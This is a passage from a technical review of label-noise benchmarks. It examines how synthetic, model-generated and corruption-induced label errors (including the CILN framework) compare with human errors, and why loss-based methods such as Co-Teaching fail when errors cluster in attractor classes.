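The share of datasets on which a classifier fails can depend heavily on how the researcher chooses the datasets. In Long and Servedio's four-example problem with 10% noise, boosting with LogitBoost's penalty fails when γ is below about 0.057. It therefore fails on 7% of datasets if the researcher draws γ evenly between 0.05 and 0.15, on 57% if they draw it evenly between 0 and 0.1, and on 88% if they draw it evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.001 and 0.1.

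One solution is to define a population of datasets and sample from it. The generator behind TabICLv2 defines one in detail. For each dataset, it picks between 2 and 10 classes and between 2 and 100 columns, then draws a random network of 2 to 32 variables linked by eight types of random function. The code is public, so anyone could draw 200 datasets, inject noise and report an average loss with a valid confidence interval.

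That interval would apply only to this generator's output. TabICLv2 bases the generator's design mostly on general principles and does not try to match the frequencies of real tables. It also discards datasets on which a simple tree-based model does no better than a constant guess, which removes some of the hardest problems and may favour trees. The TabICLv2 model itself would have an unfair advantage because it was trained on datasets from this generator.

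Real benchmarks have a milder version of the same problem. Biloš and colleagues' 49 datasets are convenient public tables with between 150 and 2,000 rows. Their interval is informative about similar tables, but it does not extend to the 6,000-row table on which Hu and Ghelichi found a flat curve, let alone to a hospital database with millions of rows.

### What a report should disclose

Since nobody can sample from all possible datasets, readers need enough detail to judge which ones a result covers. For a synthetic test of label noise, that includes:

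- the generator, its version and every setting, with the range and distribution of any setting that varied
- how the researchers chose those settings, and which others they tried and left out
- the number of datasets, the number of seeds for each, and what a new seed changes
- the rule for injecting noise and the true share of wrong labels, which flip_y overstates
- results for every dataset with clean and noisy training labels, including datasets on which no method worked
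- an interval based on the variation between datasets or, if there was only one dataset, a plain statement that the interval covers seeds alone

Researchers who report these details can make a precise claim, for example that one classifier lost less than 2 points of accuracy on 190 of 200 datasets drawn from a published generator at 20% uniform noise. Others can check that claim or test whether it holds for a different population of datasets.

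## Can realistic label noise be generated?

Even a carefully reported synthetic test can inject errors unlike any that people make. Datasets with real errors avoid this problem, but the experimenter can't choose their noise rate, and clean labels for them are expensive. Several groups have therefore tried to generate errors that depend on each example, at a rate the experimenter controls. Some calculate the errors from the features with a formula, some use the mistakes of trained models, and some fit the noise to a sample of human mistakes.

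### Error probabilities computed from features

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, give a recipe of the first kind. For each example, it works as follows:

1. Draw a flip rate q from a normal distribution centred on the target noise rate, with a standard deviation of 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1.
2. Multiply the features by random weights that belong to the example's clean class. This gives one score for every possible label.
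3. Discard the score of the clean label and convert the others into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Keep the clean label with probability 1 − q. Otherwise, draw a wrong label from the probabilities in step 3.

The features influence only which wrong label an example gets. They don't affect q, so a clear photograph is as likely to be mislabelled as a blurred one. With two classes there is only one wrong label to choose, so the recipe reduces to uniform noise, the simplest test. The cut-off at 0 also raises the noise rate. A target of 10% produces about 12.9% wrong labels, though the difference is small for targets of 20% or more.

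With many classes, the noise is much harder to learn from than uniform noise. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the random scores tend to lie far apart and one wrong label gets nearly all the probability of an error. At 50% noise, the recorded label is then about equally likely to be the correct class or one particular wrong class, whereas uniform noise would spread the errors over all nine wrong classes. In Xia and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of standard training fell from 74.5% at 10% noise to 38.9% at 50%.

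One recipe for generating label noise comes from researchers who also proposed a noise-robust method, which estimates a separate transition matrix for each image. On data with this generated noise, the method gained 9 points over standard training at 40% noise and 15 points at 50%. On Clothing1M, a million shop photographs with real labelling errors, it gained only 2.8 points. The datasets and networks differ, so this is only weak evidence that the recipe overstates the method's benefit.

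Wei and colleagues note that feature-based recipes, including those that put more errors near the class boundary or in certain groups, rest on statistical assumptions that make theoretical results easier to derive. Ma and colleagues object that random weights are unlikely to reproduce the mistakes of human experts. For their medical benchmark, they trained a network on correctly labelled images and used its predictions to choose a plausible wrong label. But they still drew the flip rates at random, so easy images were mislabelled as often as hard ones. That may be one reason methods that discard examples the model fits poorly did well on their injected noise but badly on real errors.

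### Trained models as annotators

In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) generated label errors that depend on how difficult each example is. They split a dataset in half, trained about ten to twenty different networks on the clean labels of one half and had them label the other half. Each example was given the label chosen by one of the networks, picked at random. To produce more errors, they used weaker networks. For CIFAR-10, they trained the networks for 80,000 steps to get about 11% wrong labels and for 5,000 steps to get about 48%.

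The table compares standard training on these labels with standard training on labels that have uniform noise at the same rate. PatchCamelyon consists of tissue scans with and without cancer.

| Task | Wrong labels | Accuracy (%), uniform noise | Accuracy (%), model annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon, 2 classes | 10% | 82.6 | 82.1 |
| PatchCamelyon, 2 classes | 18% | 82.2 | 78.9 |
| PatchCamelyon, 2 classes | 23% | 81.6 | 75.7 |
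| Cats vs Dogs, 2 classes | 20% | 88.8 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 19% | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 38% | 34.4 | 51.1 |

On PatchCamelyon, the network's performance barely changes under uniform label noise but drops by more than 6 points when the label errors come from other models. Testing with uniform noise alone would have made the network look robust.

The result is reversed with 100 classes. Gu and colleagues explain that model annotators mostly confuse similar classes, such as two kinds of mammal, so the errors leave the other class boundaries intact. With two classes, the errors cluster around the only boundary.

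Noise-robust methods usually improved less over standard training when the wrong labels came from model annotators than when the noise was uniform. On CIFAR-100 with 43% wrong labels, MentorMix beat standard training by 19 points under uniform noise and by 3 under model annotators' errors. The gains were also smaller under human errors, which is some evidence that model annotators produce realistic noise.

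Gu and colleagues also compared the generated labels directly with human ones. CIFAR-10H has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 images, which gives every image a distribution over the classes. The distance between two sets of distributions a and b over n images is

distance = (1/2n) × Σᵢ Σₖ |aᵢₖ − bᵢₖ|

The measure is 0 if the two sets agree on every image and 1 if they never overlap. Only about 4.8% of the human labels were wrong, so Gu and colleagues artificially increased the share of human errors to match their generated noise.

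| Labels compared with the adjusted human labels | 13% wrong | 22% wrong | 52% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.207 | 0.335 | 0.787 |
| Class-conditional noise | 0.196 | 0.320 | 0.766 |
| Model annotators | 0.180 | 0.301 | 0.742 |
| Clean labels (calculated) | 0.130 | 0.217 | 0.524 |

Model annotators come closest of the three to the human labels, but their distance is only 3% to 8% smaller than that of class-conditional noise. The last row is not in the paper but follows from the formula, because the distance between clean and noisy labels is the noise rate. Labels with no errors would have been closer to the human labels than any of the simulations. The models evidently make many of their mistakes on different images from those people get wrong, and the measure counts both the errors only models make and the errors only people make.

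Model annotators also tend to resemble each other more than human annotators do. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) used nine models to judge whether online comments were toxic. The models differed only in random seed and learning rate, and their answers were highly correlated, so a pool like this behaves more like one or two annotators than nine.

### Noise fitted to human errors

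Li and Zhu (2024), in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, object that such noise imitates the mistakes of neural networks, not those of people. Their alternative needs human labels for only a small part of the dataset. They took 2,000 images from the "worst" set of CIFAR-10N, which has about 40% wrong labels, and measured two things. One was the transition matrix. The other was how typical each image was of its class:

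ratio = (squared distances to images of its own class) / (squared distances to images of all other classes)

The numerator and denominator are both sums of distances, measured in a network's internal representation of the images. A high ratio means an image lies far from its own class and close to others. In CIFAR-10N, the share of wrong labels did rise with this ratio, but it stayed well below 100% even in the group with the highest ratios. The share did not rise with the ratio under uniform noise, and it rose too steeply to match CIFAR-10N under noise derived from a network's mistakes.

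To generate errors, Li and Zhu sort the images in each class into five groups by this ratio and give the groups the same relative error rates as in the human sample, scaled to the noise rate they want. They then give each selected image the wrong label with the highest score, which combines the human transition matrix (weight 0.1) and similarity to the other class (weight 0.9). They don't explain these weights. The human sample has only 200 images per class, or about 40 per group, so an error rate of 40% in one group has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

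At 80% noise, none of the nine methods tested exceeded 36.1% accuracy, even at its best point in training. The cause may be the noise rather than the methods. If similar images mostly get the same wrong label, that label is far more common among them than the correct one.

CIFAR-10N has human labels for all 50,000 training images, so Li and Zhu could have tested directly whether methods perform the same on generated and human errors, but they did not report such a test. Their figures for DivideMix, 91.6% at 20% noise and 89.9% at 50%, are at least close to the 92.6% that Wei and colleagues found with 40% human errors, although the networks differ.

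### CILN: corrupting the input instead of the annotator

Annotators sometimes make mistakes because they are careless or untrained, and sometimes because a scan is blurred or a form is incomplete. In June 2026, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani published a framework for the second situation, CILN (short for corruption-induced label noise), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*. It generates labels in these steps:

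1. Choose a type of corruption, such as blur, and a severity.
2. As an option, keep only the examples that every model in a pool classifies correctly before corruption. Any later error is then due to the corruption.
3. Corrupt each example and have every model in the pool predict its class.
4. Average the predicted probabilities to get a soft label.
5. For methods that need a single label, pick one model at random and record its answer.
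6. Train a classifier on these labels, together with either the original examples or the corrupted ones, and test it on clean data.

For example, a dog in a low-contrast photo may look like a black cat, so some models label it "cat". The experimenter knows why the error arose and can make it more or less likely by adjusting the contrast.

Islam and colleagues released 90 settings for three datasets: CIFAR-10, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and Adult, a table of census records with two income classes.

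| Dataset | Models in the pool | Corruptions | Settings | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 image classifiers | 15 types, such as blur, fog and low contrast, at 3 severities | 45 | 8.3% to 75.0% |
| MNIST | 4 image classifiers | Blur, rotation, added lines and others | 30 | 5.9% to 71.5% |
| Adult | XGBoost, CatBoost, TabPFN and 2 neural networks | Missing values, random noise and wrong scaling, 5 types at 3 severities | 15 | 14.7% to 26.3% |

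To check that the errors depend on the example, they define a measure called noise transition heterogeneity:

nth = (1/N) × Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − p̄‖²

Here N is the number of examples, pᵢ is the soft label of example i, and p̄ is the average soft label of its clean class. Suppose half of the dog images always get the label "dog" and the other half get "cat" 80% of the time. The average soft label is then 60% dog and 40% cat. Every image is 0.4 away from that average on both labels, so nth is 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32. If every dog image instead had a 40% chance of the label "cat", the noise rate would be the same but nth would be 0.

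Every setting that Islam and colleagues evaluated had a positive nth. This is easy to achieve, because almost any classifier is more certain about some images than others. The measure can also be positive by chance when it is calculated from a few votes instead of probabilities. For example, ten random votes per image under 48% uniform noise would give an nth of about 0.07, even though the errors do not depend on the image.

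### CILN and model annotators at the same noise rate

Islam and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with their own noise and with Gu and colleagues' model-annotator noise. The table shows accuracy on clean test images, averaged over three random seeds, for classifiers trained on uncorrupted images.

| Source of the errors | Wrong labels | Standard training (%) | Co-Teaching (%) | DivideMix (%) |
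|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model annotators | 10.8% | 84.4 | 85.6 | 69.2 |
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| Model annotators | 19.4% | 79.1 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| Moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9 | 84.3 | 67.6 |
| Model annotators | 47.8% | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
| Moderate Gaussian noise | 49.2% | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |

At low and medium noise rates, results on the two benchmarks agree. At about 48% noise, Co-Teaching beats standard training by 2.5 points on the older benchmark, which uses model annotators, but trails it by 16.3 points with contrast corruption. A researcher's advice on using Co-Teaching for very noisy data would therefore depend on which benchmark they used.

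The Co-Teaching result looks reliable. Gu and colleagues had also found Co-Teaching about 3 points ahead of standard training on their noisiest labels, and it also failed when Islam and colleagues removed the images that had confused the models before corruption.

The DivideMix result is less convincing. With only 10.8% of labels wrong, DivideMix scored 15 points below standard training, whereas Li and Zhu measured over 91% accuracy for it at 20% noise. Something other than the structure of the noise, such as the settings or the smaller training set of 22,500 images, must have lowered its score.

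### Why errors that gather in one class defeat Co-Teaching

Co-Teaching and DivideMix both use the loss to find wrong labels. The loss on an example is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label, so the loss is large when p is small.

Co-Teaching trains two networks together. In every batch, each network selects the examples with the smallest losses, and the other network trains on them. Because the networks start from different random weights, each can filter out some of the other's mistakes. DivideMix fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses to split the examples into a low-loss group and a high-loss group. It treats the labels in the low-loss group as correct and replaces those in the high-loss group with the networks' predictions.

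When label noise is uniform, correct and wrong labels are easy to separate by their loss. Suppose 47.3% of labels are wrong and a network has learned how often each label occurs among images of dogs. For a dog image, it gives "dog" a probability of 52.7% and each of the nine wrong labels 5.3%. The loss is then 0.64 for a correct label and 2.95 for a wrong one.

If 60% of a certain kind of dog image are labeled "cat" and 40% are labeled "dog", the loss is 0.51 for the wrong label and 0.92 for the correct one. Co-Teaching then keeps the mislabeled images and discards the correctly labeled ones, so it does worse than a method that trains on all the images.

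*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) gives a condition, called diagonal dominance, for loss-based selection to work. Roughly, the correct label must be more common than any particular wrong one. The paper also proposes selecting examples separately within each recorded class, because losses may not be comparable between examples with different recorded labels.

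Corruption in CILN often breaks this condition because it drives images from many classes towards the same label, which Islam and colleagues call an attractor class. With severe loss of contrast, the share of images labelled "cat" rises from 10% to 29%, and only 26% of those images are cats. Images wrongly labelled "cat" therefore make up about 21% of the dataset and 45% of all errors. With model annotators at a similar noise rate, the strongest attractor, "truck", accounts for about 23% of the errors.

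When errors outnumber correct labels in one region of the data, no method can solve the problem from the labels alone. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves a related result for two classes, showing that standard training already achieves the best possible guarantee if errors may depend on the example in any way. A noise-robust method can do better only when its assumptions about the errors are right, so the assumptions built into a benchmark's noise partly determine which method performs best.

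It is still unclear whether the dependence on individual images matters, because a transition matrix can also relabel images from many classes as "cat". Islam and colleagues could have tested this by injecting noise with the same matrix into randomly chosen images of each class, as Wei and colleagues did with human errors. If Co-Teaching failed just as badly, ordinary class-conditional noise would be enough to expose its weakness.

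### How realistic is CILN?

Islam and colleagues report that CILN's labels are closer to human labels than model annotators' labels are. They give a distance from CIFAR-10H of 0.486 for CILN with severe loss of contrast and 0.742 for the noisiest model annotators. However, the two distances appear to be measured from different reference points, because Gu and colleagues' paper gives 0.742 as the distance from human labels with artificially added errors.

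That figure cannot be the distance from the original human labels. The distance between two sets of labels is at most the sum of their error rates and at least the difference. Gu and colleagues' noisiest labels were 52.4% wrong and the human labels 4.8% wrong, so the distance between them is between 0.48 and 0.57. CILN's 0.486 may therefore be no better than theirs.

The measure also mostly reflects the noise rate. For CILN's noisiest settings, the distance almost equals the share of wrong labels. It is 0.486 when 47.3% of labels are wrong and 0.653 when 64.6% are. People made few errors on the original images, so the settings with the least noise come closest to human labels. The ten closest all used mild weather effects or mild digital changes, such as altered brightness. In these tests, Co-Teaching failed only at settings with a high noise rate, which are the least like human labels by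 this measure.

Islam and colleagues acknowledge that CIFAR-10H does not show how people would label severely corrupted images. A person looking at a very grainy picture might guess any animal, whereas the models in the pool often answer "frog". Asking crowd workers to label a few thousand corrupted images would show whether human errors are concentrated in the same classes as the models' errors.

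The attractor classes also depend on which models are in the pool, a limitation stated in the paper, so four other models might have produced a different pattern. All the tests of noise-robust methods used CIFAR-10, so nobody knows whether Co-Teaching would fail in the same way on MNIST or Adult.

### What is missing for tabular data

Research on label noise has largely neglected tables. Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) counted over 50 recent papers on the subject, of which only 7 used tabular data. Their benchmark for finding label errors, *AQuA*, includes six tables, but each row has a single label. Without several labels per row, a researcher can't measure how much annotators disagree or tell which rows they find difficult, so tables have no equivalent of CIFAR-10H.

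CILN's 15 settings for Adult are a useful start. They include errors that occur in real databases, such as missing values and numbers in the wrong units. Like SYNLABEL's feature hiding, they produce labels based on incomplete information. But even good classifiers get about 13% of Adult wrong without any corruption, so at the mildest setting, where 14.7% of labels are wrong, most of the errors probably come from the ordinary limits of the models.

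These labels are also unsuitable for testing TabPFN, because TabPFN is one of the five models that produced them. About a fifth of the labels are its predictions, and its own errors may be unusually easy for it to learn. A fair test of TabPFN would exclude it from the models that generate the labels.

A wrong label in a table often has nothing to do with how a classifier would label the row. A clerk may pick the wrong code from a menu, or a hospital may record the diagnosis that the insurer pays for. No pool of models would make these mistakes unless someone programmed them in.

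### A comparison with audited errors

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) states that understanding such noise would require a high-quality dataset with real human error patterns. The best way to test a generator's realism is on data where every example has both its original label and one from a careful audit. CIFAR-10N, AlleNoise and the DRTiD retinal photographs all have both labels, although AlleNoise covers only errors that somebody noticed.

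A decisive experiment would have four steps:

1. Use one part of the audited data to set up each generator, including a plain transition matrix as the control.
2. Generate errors in the rest of the data at the same rate as the real ones.
3. Train the same classifiers on the real errors and on each kind of generated error, and test them all on audited labels.
4. Compare the loss of accuracy, the ranking of the methods and how often each classifier repeats the annotators' mistakes on new examples.

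A generator would pass if, on several datasets, it predicted the results on real errors clearly better than the transition matrix did. The matrix would be hard to beat on CIFAR-100, where it already reproduced both the damage done by crowd workers' errors and the ranking of the methods fairly well. It greatly underestimated the damage on CIFAR-10, so a better generator could show an improvement there.

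Researchers could run this experiment now on images and text, but for tables someone would first have to collect the data, for example by having doctors recheck a random sample of the diagnoses in a hospital's billing records.
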